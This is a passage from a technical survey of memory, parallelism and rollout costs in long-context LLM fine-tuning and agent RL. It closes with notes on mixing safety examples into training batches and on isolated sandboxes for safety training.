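The MLP processes each token separately, so the GPU can tile it too. Bekman and colleagues ran one MLP from Llama 8B on 256,000 tokens in 63 pieces, which cut the working memory to about a tenth. They did not tile attention, which needs the whole sequence. StreamBP does compute attention in pieces. It keeps the layer's keys and values in memory and processes one block of queries at a time. It also skips masked query-key pairs that its baseline computes, which made it 13% faster than ordinary checkpointing at 24,000 tokens.

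Small software details can make memory use grow with the square of sequence length again. Hugging Face's library builds an attention mask with an entry for every pair of tokens, unless it is using FlashAttention-2. The mask takes 29 GiB at 125,000 tokens and 116 GiB at 250,000. Bekman and colleagues had to patch the library to stop it from creating the mask. A list of token positions serves the same purpose and takes 0.2 MiB.

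### Moving checkpoints to CPU memory

With long enough sequences, even the checkpoints become too large to keep in GPU memory. Bekman and colleagues calculate that for Llama 8B at 125,000 tokens, they take up 125,000 × 4,096 × 2 × 32 bytes, or 30.5 GiB. Their system, ALST, copies each checkpoint to CPU memory during the forward pass and back to the GPU for the backward pass. GPU memory use then stops growing with each layer, so the peak doesn't depend on the number of layers.

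Offloading adds time for copying data. Over a link that moves 50 GB per second, sending 30.5 GiB out and back would take about 1.3 seconds, a small addition to the roughly 40 seconds of computation at that length. Copying time grows in proportion to sequence length and attention time grows faster, so copying takes a smaller share of the total as sequences get longer. ALST's first version did not overlap copying with computation, but the GPUs still performed slightly more operations per second with offloading at 2.4 million tokens than without it at 1.1 million.

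CPU memory then becomes the limit. For Llama 70B at three million tokens on 32 GPUs, the checkpoints take 915 GiB on each eight-GPU server. In several tests of large models, Bekman and colleagues ran out of the 1.9 terabytes of CPU memory per server while the GPUs still had memory free.

They also measured how far each remedy extends the sequence for Llama 8B on eight H100s. The last column multiplies the time of a step by the number of GPUs that work on one sequence:

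| Set-up | Longest sequence (tokens) | Time per step | GPU time per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with checkpointing | 32,000 | 17 s | 17 s |
| Tiled loss added | 160,000 | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 3 s |
| One sequence split over all eight GPUs | 1.1 million | 9 min 24 s | 1.3 h |
| Checkpoints moved to CPU memory | 2.4 million | 43 min 30 s | 5.8 h |
| Tiled MLP added | 3.7 million | 1 h 47 min 35 s | 14.3 h |

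Tiling the loss increased the maximum length fivefold on the same hardware, so the logits had been limiting the baseline to 32,000 tokens. Tiling the MLP raised the limit only from 1.1 to 1.2 million tokens while the checkpoints were still on the GPU, but it helped much more once they were no longer there.

### Why a sequence that fits can still be expensive

ALST trained Llama 8B on a sequence of 500,000 tokens on one H100 by using all the remedies that work on a single GPU and also keeping the weights in CPU memory. The baseline's limit was 32,000 tokens. A step took 26 seconds at 32,000 tokens and 16 minutes 50 seconds at 500,000, so a sequence about 16 times as long took 39 times as long to process. One pass over a thousand examples would take about 7 GPU-hours at the shorter length and 280 at the longer one.

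None of the remedies reduces the computation for attention. Llama 8B needs about six times as many operations per token at 500,000 tokens as at 32,000, according to the two-term formula. Time per token increased only about 2.5-fold, because the GPU was far from fully busy at the shorter length. It was probably waiting for weights and optimiser states to arrive from CPU memory, a delay that takes up a smaller share of a longer step.

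*MegaTrain* (2026), which keeps only one layer's activations on the GPU at a time, shows the same pattern on an Nvidia GH200. Doubling the sequence from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens left memory use between 80 and 90 GB but raised the time per step from just under 4 minutes to 14.5 minutes.

In *Out of the Memory Barrier*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that memory, not training time, is the severe constraint on long-context training. Their system processes a sequence in chunks, recomputes activations as needed, and carries forward only the keys and values of earlier chunks. For Qwen2.5-7B, each additional 10,000 tokens of context takes only 10 MB more GPU memory. The keys and values for that many tokens take up over 500 MB in this model, so nearly all of them must be stored elsewhere. They trained the model on sequences of four million tokens using one H200 GPU, which has 141 GB of memory.

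Their argument is convincing for sequences of a few tens of thousands of tokens, the length of many agent runs. A step at 32,000 tokens takes less than half a minute, and the main obstacle is running out of memory just beyond that length. The argument is much weaker at hundreds of thousands of tokens, where a step fits in memory but takes a quarter of an hour.

Packing many short examples into one long sequence takes fewer computing resources than training on a single long example, but Bekman and colleagues warn that it doesn't teach a model to handle long sequences, which requires examples that are themselves long.

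### What LoRA saves

Many teams fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) because it needs less memory. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices, A and B, so the layer computes Y = X(W + AB), where X holds the inputs with one row per token. Training changes only A and B, which made up 0.45% of the model's parameters in the experiments in *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (Tenison, Ahn and colleagues, 2026).

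For an 8-billion-parameter model, the fixed part falls from 144 GB to under 17 GB. The frozen weights still take 16 GB, but gradients and optimiser states exist only for the added weights. At 18 bytes per trained parameter, those take about 0.6 GB. Storing the frozen weights in 4-bit numbers, as a variant called QLoRA does, would save another 12 GB.

Most of the activation memory remains. Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-LoRA*, show why with the gradients of the two matrices. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, then:

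gradient of B = (XA)ᵀG

gradient of A = XᵀGBᵀ

A LoRA adapter multiplies a layer's input X by two small matrices, A and then B. Computing the gradient for B requires only XA, which is narrow, but computing the gradient for A requires the full input X, with thousands of numbers for every token. The gradient also has to pass through the frozen layers to reach the adapters below them, which requires the intermediate results of attention and the MLP.

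*LongLoRA* includes a direct comparison. The team trained Llama2-7B for 1,000 steps on eight A100 GPUs, with checkpointing and FlashAttention-2:

| Sequence length (tokens) | Memory per GPU, all weights (GB) | Memory per GPU, LoRA (GB) | Hours, all weights | Hours, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| 16,384 | 57.4 | 34.7 | 16.3 | 14.0 |
| 32,768 | 68.8 | 46.5 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
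| 65,536 | Out of memory | 71.1 | – | 92.5 |

LoRA saved 20 to 23 GB of memory at every length where both methods ran. Between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, memory grew by 22.5 GB with full training and by 20.8 GB with LoRA. The time saved shrank from 19% to 8%. LoRA avoids computing gradients for the frozen weights, but it does the same attention work as full training, and that work makes up a growing share of the total as sequences get longer.

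LoRA therefore allows longer sequences by freeing a fixed amount of memory. The benefit depends on how much of the GPU the model had occupied. Luo and colleagues measured the maximum sequence length for SFT with checkpointing and found that LoRA raised it from 15,700 to 30,600 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 28,500 to 36,500 for the 4-billion-parameter one. With LoRA, a 32-billion-parameter model fit on the 80 GB GPU, but its frozen weights left room for only 5,900 tokens.

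Training even fewer parameters doesn't reduce memory use. Tenison and colleagues compared LoRA with IA3, which trains only 0.01% of the parameters. On long reading-comprehension tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, IA3 used 53 GB and LoRA used 52.1 GB. Their own adapter trains more parameters than either but used 38.3 GB, with almost the same accuracy as LoRA. It computes one correction from a summary of the sequence (the average over all tokens plus the last token) and adds it at every position, so it may be poorly suited to teaching an agent to stop at one particular step of a long run.

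Other methods compress the activations that LoRA keeps. Zhang and colleagues save the narrow XA and a small matrix that approximately reconstructs X, which lowers total peak memory by up to about 20%. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports about 80% less activation memory than LoRA by storing a much smaller approximation. Both methods discard some information, which makes Zhang and colleagues' gradient for A approximate. Recomputation, tiling and offloading leave the gradient unchanged apart from rounding, so they are the safer first choice for a team that needs longer sequences.

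## Splitting one sequence across many GPUs

The usual way to use more GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU processes different examples, and at the end of a step the GPUs combine their gradients so that they all make the same update. This doesn't make room for longer sequences, as the baseline of Bekman and colleagues showed.

Two other common methods divide the model. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU some of the layers, and tensor parallelism gives each GPU a part of every weight matrix. *BASP* (Ghimire and Calhoun, 2026) argues that neither solves the problem of long sequences, because pipelines leave GPUs idle waiting for each other and tensor parallelism doesn't divide the sequence, which is what fills the memory.

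Context parallelism, also called sequence parallelism, divides a single sequence across GPUs. With eight GPUs and a 131,072-token example, each GPU takes 16,384 tokens. Most of the model works on each token separately, so the GPUs can run the MLP and compute the loss without exchanging any activations. However, the target for a GPU's last token is the first token on the next GPU, and Hugging Face's standard loss function drops that target when the sequence is split. Bekman and colleagues had to shift the targets before dividing the sequence.

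Attention is harder to split because each token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and most of those are on other GPUs. There are two main ways to get them to the GPU that needs them.

### Ulysses: each GPU takes some of the heads

Jacobs, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *DeepSpeed Ulysses*, exploit the fact that attention heads work independently of each other. Each layer goes through four steps:

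1. Each GPU computes queries, keys and values for its own stretch of the sequence, for all heads.
2. The GPUs exchange these, so that each one ends up with the whole sequence but only some of the heads.
3. Each GPU runs ordinary attention on its heads.
4. A second exchange returns the outputs, and each GPU again has all heads for its own stretch.

Llama 8B has 32 query heads, which share 8 key/value heads. With eight GPUs, each handles four query heads and one key/value head over all 131,072 tokens. Any attention program will work because it receives a complete sequence.

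For P GPUs, a sequence of s tokens and a layer of width d, Jacobs and colleagues calculate the traffic over each link in the forward pass:

numbers sent per layer ≈ 4·s·d / P

If a team doubles both the sequence length and the number of GPUs, the traffic per link stays the same. In the older scheme of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training library, the traffic per link is 4·s·d regardless of the number of GPUs.

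Shared key/value heads reduce the factor of 4 to 2.5 in Llama 8B, so the exchanges total about 0.34 GB per layer in this example. Bekman and colleagues' servers move 450 GB per second between their GPUs, so the exchanges for all 32 layers would take about 0.02 seconds, compared with about 1.6 seconds of arithmetic. Over a network at 12.5 GB per second, they would take almost 0.9 seconds. Attention can't start until the data has arrived, so the exchange time adds to the arithmetic time.

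Ghimire and Calhoun profiled a 3-billion-parameter Llama on A100 GPUs and found that the exchanges took 34% of execution time. They made training 1.17 to 1.31 times as fast by using smaller groups of GPUs when a step processes several sequences at once. For instance, with eight GPUs and two sequences, four GPUs share each sequence instead of all eight sharing both.

The number of attention heads limits how many GPUs can share a sequence. Fang and Zhao (2024), in *USP*, put the maximum for Llama 8B at 8 GPUs, which is its number of key/value heads. Bekman and colleagues reach 32 GPUs by copying key/value heads to several GPUs. The heads must also divide evenly among the GPUs, so a model with 9 query heads can use 3 or 9 GPUs but not 8.

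Ulysses also needs memory for the exchange, in buffers as large as the queries, keys and values. *Untied Ulysses* (Ghadia, Abraham and colleagues, 2026) processes a few heads at a time and reuses the buffers. For Qwen3-32B on eight GPUs, this cuts the memory for these intermediate results by 87.5%. With this method, eight H100s trained Llama 8B on sequences of five million tokens, over 25% longer than earlier methods allowed.

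### Ring attention: keys and values go round

In *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, the GPUs form a ring, and each keeps its own queries throughout. While a GPU computes attention between its queries and its own block of keys and values, it sends a copy of that block to the next GPU and receives another block from the previous one. It then repeats the process with the new block, until its queries have been compared with every key they may attend to. It combines the partial results the same way FlashAttention does, so the output is the same as on one GPU apart from rounding.

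The transfers cost no extra time if computing with a block takes longer than sending the next one. Computing with a block of c tokens takes 4·d·c² operations, and sending its keys and values takes 4·c·d bytes. For a GPU that performs F operations per second with a link of B bytes per second, the condition is therefore:

c ≥ F / B

An A100 needs blocks of about 1,000 tokens over NVLink, the fast connection inside a server, and about 25,000 over a 12.5 GB/s InfiniBand network. The paper recommends six times these lengths per GPU, or about 6,000 tokens over NVLink and 150,000 over InfiniBand. Under these conditions, the maximum sequence length grows with the number of GPUs. With 32 A100s, the maximum for a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 128,000 tokens to about four million.

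A plain ring divides the work unevenly because early tokens attend to few others. Fang and Zhao show that with four GPUs, the last one does nearly seven times as much work as the first. Giving each GPU one piece from the beginning of the sequence and a matching piece from the end evens out the work. Even then, they find that a ring runs slower than Ulysses, because attention is less efficient on small blocks.

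This is how the two schemes compare, with traffic by Fang and Zhao's count:

| | Ulysses | Ring attention |
|---|---|---|
| What the GPUs exchange | Queries, keys, values, outputs | Keys and values |
| Numbers sent per layer, forward and backward | 8·s·d / P | 4·s·d |
| The same for Llama 8B on eight GPUs | 0.6·s·d | 1·s·d |
| Transfers overlap with attention | No | Yes, if blocks are long enough |
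| Most GPUs per sequence | Number of heads | No fixed limit |

Fang and Zhao combine the two, using Ulysses within each server and a ring between servers. On 16 A800 GPUs, they trained Llama 8B on 208,000-token sequences at 47% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate. To train on 256,000-token sequences, *Motif 3* (2026) instead uses Ulysses in the layers with full attention and a ring in the layers where tokens attend only to a recent window.

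### What the shared GPUs can't do

When eight GPUs share one sequence, they work on one example at a time instead of eight. Each example finishes sooner, so the number of examples per GPU-hour would stay the same if communication took no time. In practice, communication lowers that number, and Fang and Zhao advise using data parallelism first and splitting sequences only when the batch has too few to give each GPU its own.

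The SFT run in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) used 128 GPUs in groups of eight, with each group processing one packed sequence of 262,144 tokens at a time. Only 16 sequences could be in progress at once, so each update of 128 sequences took eight rounds.

Splitting sequences across GPUs reduces the number processed at once, which can be an advantage on a very large cluster. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of 1,024 GPUs that each process one sequence. Lengthening each sequence from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens would raise the batch from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and overly large batches can make the model worse. Splitting each sequence across four GPUs would keep the batch at 8 million tokens.

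### Why INTELLECT-3 didn't use it

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Prime Intellect got context parallelism running and then decided against it. The team used RL on up to 512 H200 GPUs to train a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The model's outputs grew longer during training. With the weights and optimiser states spread over 32 GPUs, full activation checkpointing and FlashAttention-3, the team could train on sequences of 48,000 tokens, but some of the harder tasks needed at least 64,000.

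Ring attention over two GPUs raised the maximum sequence length to 256,000 tokens. Splitting a sequence in two should only about double the limit, so other settings presumably changed as well. Each pair of GPUs now worked on one sequence, which halved data parallelism, and accuracy got worse. Ring attention is mathematically exact, so the loss of accuracy probably came from the software, which required a version of PyTorch that was still experimental.

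The team moved the checkpoints to CPU memory instead. At 48,000 tokens these took about 18 GB (46 layers × 48,000 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes). Moving them let the same hardware handle 72,000 tokens and reduced efficiency by only roughly 0.1%. That length was enough for the team's tasks. For agent runs of a few tens of thousands of tokens, saving memory on each GPU is the better first step, and context parallelism becomes necessary only when those savings are not enough.

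### Short and long sequences in one batch

Real training data mixes sequences of different lengths, and the GPUs have to wait for the slowest one before each update. In their work on nested sequence parallelism (NSP), Wang and colleagues examined three public records of sequence lengths. About 94% of the samples were shorter than 8,000 tokens, and only 0.12% were longer than 128,000. In the training batch they measured, two of the longer length classes, most likely the two above 128,000 tokens, held about 25% of the tokens but took about 81% of the computation. Sequences under 16,000 tokens took only 13%.

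Packing is the first remedy. In *Hierarchical Balance Packing*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned on a public instruction dataset with a maximum length of 128,000 tokens. Training took 38 GPU-days with random batches and 5.2 with packed ones.

But packs with equal numbers of tokens can need very different amounts of attention computation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Libra* that one 40,000-token sample needs about ten times as much as ten 4,000-token samples. In Llama 8B, total computation differs by only about 1.6 times because the parameter term is the same, but the gap widens quickly at greater lengths. The training data used in *Libra* has a median sample length of 644 tokens and a maximum near one million. With million-token packs, a 16-fold increase in GPUs, from 16 to 256, raised throughput only 4.42 times.

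Smaller runs have the same problem. In *Revisiting Parameter Server in LLM Post-Training*, Wan, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long documents and records of software-engineering agents, using up to 32 A100s. GPUs were idle up to 50% of the time in long-sequence SFT, even with good packing. When the weights are split across GPUs, the GPUs normally fetch each layer's weights at the same time, so they wait for each other at every layer, not just at the end of the step.

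Context parallelism with a fixed group size works poorly when sequence lengths vary. *Training Variable Long Sequences with Data-Centric Parallel* (2026) notes that large groups waste time on communication for short sequences, while small groups don't have enough memory for long ones.

### What flexible systems recover

Several systems from 2026 adapt to the sequence lengths in each batch. *Efficient Scaling of LLM Training with Flexible Context Parallelism* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forms new groups of GPUs for every portion of the batch. It uses a ring, so a group can have three or five GPUs, whereas Ulysses systems mostly use powers of two. A planner on the CPU works out the next grouping in milliseconds while the GPUs work on the current one.

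Groups of this kind are separate, so one can still finish before another. NSP lets groups overlap, so a GPU can belong to a group of 64 for one very long sequence and process short sequences alone or in a small group during the same pass. *Libra* keeps the groups fixed and moves pieces of attention work between them, within a pool of limited size so that communication doesn't grow with the cluster. Wan and colleagues change only how GPUs fetch weights: each GPU fetches them when it needs them, and all the GPUs wait for each other once per update.

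| System | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed | Up to 1.46 on average, 2.24 on very uneven batches |
| *NSP* | Best fixed group size | Up to 1.48 |
| *NSP* | FlexSP, which uses separate groups | Up to 1.16 |
| *Libra* | Ulysses with fixed groups | 1.58 to 3.24 |
| *Libra* | WLB-LLM, which rearranges the data, on 256 GPUs | 1.44 on average |
| Wan and colleagues | Standard sharded training, SFT | Up to 1.36 |
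| Wan and colleagues | The same, RL without generation | Up to 1.10 |

The baselines and data differ too much to rank the results. The gains also depend on scale. *Libra*'s advantage over WLB-LLM was only 9% to 14% on 64 GPUs.

### A few long safety examples among many short ones

None of these teams trained on safety data, but the operation counts for Llama 8B show how it would affect training time. Suppose eight GPUs each take a pack of 131,072 tokens. Seven packs contain 300-token safety examples, about 3,000 in all, and the eighth is a single long agent record. The long record needs about three times as much computation as each of the other packs, so the step takes about three times as long as it would with only short examples, and the GPUs are idle for about 60% of their combined time. With packs of 32,768 tokens, the long record makes the step only about 1.5 times as long. Without packing,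 if seven GPUs each took one short example and the eighth took a 30,000-token example, the seven would finish in under 1% of the time the eighth needed.

*SparseBalance* (2026) finds a similar split in ChatQA2, a real long-context fine-tuning dataset where most sequences are either under 4,000 or over 16,000 tokens.

A team with only a few long examples can process them separately from the short ones. Yao and colleagues sort examples into packs of several lengths, give each length its own group size and checkpointing settings, and alternate between them during training. Compared with ordinary packing, this cut training on mixed short and long data from 2.95 to 2.04 GPU-days for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 57.1 to 23.8 for the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2. Performance on short and long tasks held up, though they had to start with the shorter data and adjust the loss calculation to keep training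 stable. *Skrull* (2025), a scheduler for the same kind of mixture, was on average 3.76 times as fast as DeepSpeed.

Small safety teams can already use some of this work because Niu et al. and Wan et al. have published their code. NSP and *Libra* were built for internal training systems at ByteDance and Alibaba.

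## Generating long episodes in reinforcement learning

Before each RL update, the model has to generate its part of every episode one token at a time and wait after each action for a tool to return a result. This stage, called the rollout, usually takes longer than the update for long agent tasks.

### One episode from start to reward

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes how Amazon trains coding agents. Each task consists of a bug report, a code repository, tests and an image, which is a stored copy of all the software the task needs. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment created from that image.

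| Step | What happens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | A machine fetches the image and starts the sandbox | Network, disk and CPU |
| Prefill | The GPU processes the instructions and the task | GPU arithmetic |
| Decoding | The model writes its reasoning and a tool call, one token at a time | GPU memory bandwidth |
| Tool call | The sandbox runs the command | CPU, or a remote service |
| Wait | The episode's KV cache stays in GPU memory, unused | GPU memory capacity |
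| Prefill of the tool output | The GPU processes the new tokens | GPU arithmetic |
| Scoring | Tests or a judge model assess the episode | CPU for tests, GPU for a judge |

The steps from decoding to the second prefill repeat, often dozens of times. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training recipe of this kind, in which an episode ends when the model answers without calling a tool, when it uses up its allowance of calls or tokens, or when something crashes. In Amazon's system, the trainer then extracts the agent's changes to the code, applies them in a fresh sandbox and runs the tests there.

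The model and the sandbox take turns, and the model is usually slower. In the runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, a sandbox was idle for 74% to 91% of its lifetime while the model generated its next action. The sandbox's processors and memory stay reserved during that time, but the team estimates that sandboxes cost only 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs.

### Why memory bandwidth limits decoding

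For each new token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory again. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on an H800, reading 16 GB at 3.35 terabytes per second takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate, about 1/300 as long. A GPU generating a single episode therefore can't produce more than about 210 tokens per second.

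Episodes generated together share each pass over the weights, but every episode has its own KV cache, and attention has to read the whole of it for each new token. Its size follows from the design of the model:

KV cache per token = 2 × layers × key/value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For Llama 8B, the cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. Other models of this size are similar. For example, *Dynamic HBM Repartitioning for Multi-Turn MoE Serving* (2026) reports a cache of about 1.4 GiB for 10,000 tokens on Qwen3-8B.

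An 80 GB GPU has roughly 60 GiB left for KV caches after loading Llama 8B. This is how many episodes fit, and the most that an H800 could generate if reading memory were the only delay:

| | Episodes of 2,048 tokens | Episodes of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache per episode | 0.25 GiB | 4 GiB |
| Episodes in 60 GiB | 240 | 15 |
| Time to read weights and caches once | 24 ms | 24 ms |
| Tokens per second, each episode | 42 | 42 |
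| Tokens per second, all episodes | 10,000 | 620 |

The GPU reads the same amount of memory in both cases, but it generates 240 tokens per read with short episodes and only 15 with long ones. Each token in a long episode therefore takes 16 times as much GPU time to generate. The operation count per token for a dense 8-billion-parameter model rises by only about half between these lengths, so it is a poor guide to the GPU time this stage needs.

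Adding GPUs speeds up rollouts less than proportionally. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench, a collection of real software-repair tasks. Increasing the number of rollout GPUs from 16 to 24 shortened the rollout by only 10.3%. The extra GPUs took over some of the episodes, but each copy of the model still had to read all its weights for every token, even though it was handling fewer episodes. The team estimated that even with enough GPUs for each copy to handle only one episode, the rollout would take 216 seconds, compared with 164 seconds for the update.

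### Reading the history once or many times

Every turn of an episode begins with the whole history up to that point. If the KV cache from the previous turn is still in memory, the GPU only has to process the new tokens, usually the latest tool output. *RR-Evict* (2026) describes this as normal for a multi-turn episode, where only the first turn requires a full prefill.

Without the cache, the GPU would have to process the history again at every turn. In an episode of 40 turns that each add 800 tokens, the GPU processes 32,000 tokens in total with caching. Without it, the GPU processes 800 tokens at the first turn, 1,600 at the second and so on, for a total of 656,000. For an episode of T equal turns, the GPU processes (T + 1)/2 times as many tokens without the cache, so caching saves more in longer episodes.

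When there is enough memory, most of an agent's input tokens are already in the cache from earlier calls. *TripleKV* (2026) cites a range of 84.6% to 99.5% for agents whose prompts reach 100,000 tokens and which may call the model 100 times per task. Caching can shorten training substantially. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured rollouts up to 3.4 times as fast with caching as without it, in a test with Qwen3-8B on eight GPUs.

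While an agent waits for a tool, its cache occupies gigabytes of memory that other episodes could use. If memory fills up, the software that runs the model may delete, or evict, the oldest parts of the cache, and the GPU has to process those tokens again when the tool finishes. The software may also have to suspend an episode in the middle of a response. *EfficientAgent* (2026) counts such suspensions separately, because the software later resumes the episode by recomputing its keys and values.

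For Llama 8B, a repeated prefill of 32,768 tokens takes about 1.6 seconds on a GPU that performs 500 trillion operations per second. In that time the same GPU could generate about 1,000 tokens for the 15 episodes in the table above. One eviction is tolerable, but an episode with 40 turns can have many.

### What happens to the cache under load

In *WAR* (workload-aware rollouts), Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the cache stops working as the number of episodes grows. They ran Qwen3-32B on software tasks using 16 H100 GPUs, split into four groups that each held one copy of the model. The model attempted each task eight times, in episodes of up to 120 turns and 96,000 tokens.

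With 4 or 8 tasks per batch, the GPUs found over 90% of the history in the cache, compared with about 10% with 64 tasks. The standard scheduler always sent an episode back to the group of GPUs that had handled it before, but the cache there had often disappeared during long tool calls.

This is unsurprising given how much cache the episodes need. Qwen3-32B uses 256 KiB of cache per token, twice as much as Llama 8B, so a group of four H100s has room for about 30 episodes of 32,000 tokens. Each group had 16 episodes to serve at 8 tasks per batch and 128 at 64 tasks.

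*WAR*'s scheduler holds requests in a central queue and decides which to release and where to send them. It gives priority to episodes whose sandbox is about to expire, then to those likely to finish soon, because finishing them frees memory for longer ones. It also prefers GPUs that already hold the episode's history. With 64 tasks per batch, the scheduler kept the hit rate at about 50% and raised generation speed by 47%.

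For small batches, Xu and colleagues used a different method. Coding agents often repeat themselves, so the system looks up how similar passages continued in earlier episodes and proposes the next few tokens. The model checks all of them in one pass over the weights and keeps the ones it would have generated itself. This made generation 48% faster with 4 tasks per batch but only 5% faster with 64, because the GPUs then had little spare capacity for checking the proposed tokens. The two methods together gave speedups of 32% to 63%, depending on the batch size. Each test lasted only five training steps, and the team kept only runs with nearly the same workload as the baseline, so these figures measure speed and not the quality of the trained model.

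A sandbox shuts down if it sits idle for a set time, which ends the episode early. In one of the team's tests, the scheduler ignored this deadline, and the model wrote 41% fewer tokens at 64 tasks per batch because so many episodes were cut short. Rollouts also finished much sooner, which could be mistaken for an improvement in speed. If unsafe actions tend to come late in a run, these are the episodes a safety team most needs to keep.

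Other systems move idle caches out of the GPU. *TripleKV* predicts how long a tool call will take and brings the agent's cache into CPU memory ahead of time, so the GPU can copy it back rather than recompute it. Shortening the history can increase recomputation, because a cache is valid only up to the first changed token. In *EfficientAgent*'s tests, methods that rewrite early parts of the history as a summary saved memory but lowered the cache hit rate from 96.5% to between 51% and 61%.

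### Reading is fast and writing is slow

Most of the tokens in an agent episode come from tools, but generating the few that the model writes can take most of the time. Zhu and colleagues recorded one stretch of a rollout with Qwen3-30B-A3B on SWE-bench. Prefill accounted for 97% of the tokens and 26% of the time. Decoding accounted for the other 3% of the tokens and 74% of the time, so each token the model wrote took about 80 times as long as one it only read.

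Prefill and decoding also interfere with each other when they share a GPU. Each GPU generated about 400 tokens per second until a tool output arrived, then slowed down while processing it. A developer can avoid this by giving prefill and decoding separate GPUs, but the KV cache must then be copied between them. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, using separate GPUs was 9.7% faster than sharing at a batch size of 32 but 6.1% slower at 96.

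The balance depends on the task, so H800 and H20 chips were each faster on different tasks in the *ROLLART* tests by Gao and colleagues. On FrozenLake, a game that takes 20 to 100 turns and needs a lot of prefill, two H800s took as little as 53% as long as six H20s. On mathematics problems with fewer than five turns, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s. Tasks on the team's production clusters fell into two clear groups, with either fewer than five turns or more than ten.

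Software repair has features of both. It takes many turns, and *ROLLART* classes it as prefill-heavy. But decoding still took three quarters of the time in the period that Zhu and colleagues recorded, probably because a coding agent writes explanations and code, whereas a move in a simple game takes only a few tokens.

### Where the time of a training step goes

Gao and colleagues also broke down complete training steps. They trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench tasks with 32 H800s, a batch size of 128 and a maximum of 32,000 tokens. The averages are for five steps in which everything worked:

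| Part of the step | Share | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Generation by the model | 54% | 198 |
| Training | 23% | 84 |
| Environment start-up | 15% | 55 |
| Everything else | 8% | 29 |
| Total | 100% | 366 |

In five other steps, some environments failed to start in time, and the average rose to 513 seconds. Start-up took 78% of the rollout in these steps, so the GPUs mostly waited for sandboxes. The usual causes were many machines downloading images over the same network at once and too many containers starting on the same machine. Such failures occurred in about one production step in ten.

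Other teams report that the rollout takes a larger share of training time. Gao and colleagues measured over 70% in *ROSE*, for Qwen3 models on a game and on simulated household tasks. Zhu and colleagues found 81.8% for Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench, even though they gave the rollout 32 GPUs and the update only 8. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) cite work that reports a share above 90%.

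Part of the disagreement comes from what "rollout" covers. The 54% includes only the time the model spends generating text, while "rollout" normally also includes starting the environments and running the tools. Adding the time to start the environments brings *ROLLART*'s figure to 69%, close to the one in *ROSE*.

The rollout's reported share of a step still differs, at 69% and 82%, for the same model, benchmark and type of GPU. The division of GPUs doesn't explain the gap in any simple way, since the share rose only to about 85% when Zhu and colleagues halved the number of rollout GPUs to 16. The teams also used different batch sizes and software, and Zhu and colleagues ran the rollout and the update on separate GPUs, so no single share applies to every setup. The choice of figure matters when planning improvements. Doubling the rollout's speed shortens a step by 27% if the rollout takes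 54% of the step, and by 41% if it takes 82%.

Good engineering shortens environment start-up more than any other part of generating an episode, and no comparable fix exists for decoding. Gao and colleagues put copies of the images closer to the machines that needed them, and over 99.99% of environments then started within a minute. At Amazon, creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. Waiting for an agent's sandbox took up at most 0.9% of a training step there, partly because other episodes continued in the meantime.

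### A sandbox where harm has no effect

In a safety episode, the agent must be able to do the wrong thing, or training can't discourage it. If the tools block every attempt to delete a database or send a confidential file, the model doesn't learn to hold back on its own. The action has to appear to work without affecting any real person or system.

The least resource-intensive way to arrange this is to invent the environment. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with RL on 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful, 235 ambiguous and 118 harmless. It collected 805 tools from existing benchmarks and used GPT-5.1 to write the user's request and the environment for each task. The model attempted every task eight times, with at most four turns per conversation. For Qwen3-8B, the average failure rate on four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score on a test of ordinary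 tool use fell from 83.7 to 79.5.

Such environments avoid most of the compute and memory demands described in this section, but their episodes also lack a long history. Loye and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic scenarios may not reflect real deployments, where side effects and the user's intentions are harder to determine. They gave a fixed score of −0.5 to any episode that ran out of tokens before finishing, because the scoring rules require a complete record. When training on longer tasks, a rule like this would penalise careful agents as well as aimless ones whenever the token limit is too low.

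An agent that runs real commands needs strong isolation. Graviet and colleagues compared containers, which share their host's operating system, with virtual machines, which are safer because they don't. The slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. Over an episode of 150 actions, though, the total was 42.5 seconds for the slowest and 23.4 for the fastest, excluding the model's own time. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, and a hosted sandbox started fastest in their tests. Even so, their figures suggest that strong isolation is practical in long episodes, where the start-up time is spread over many actions.

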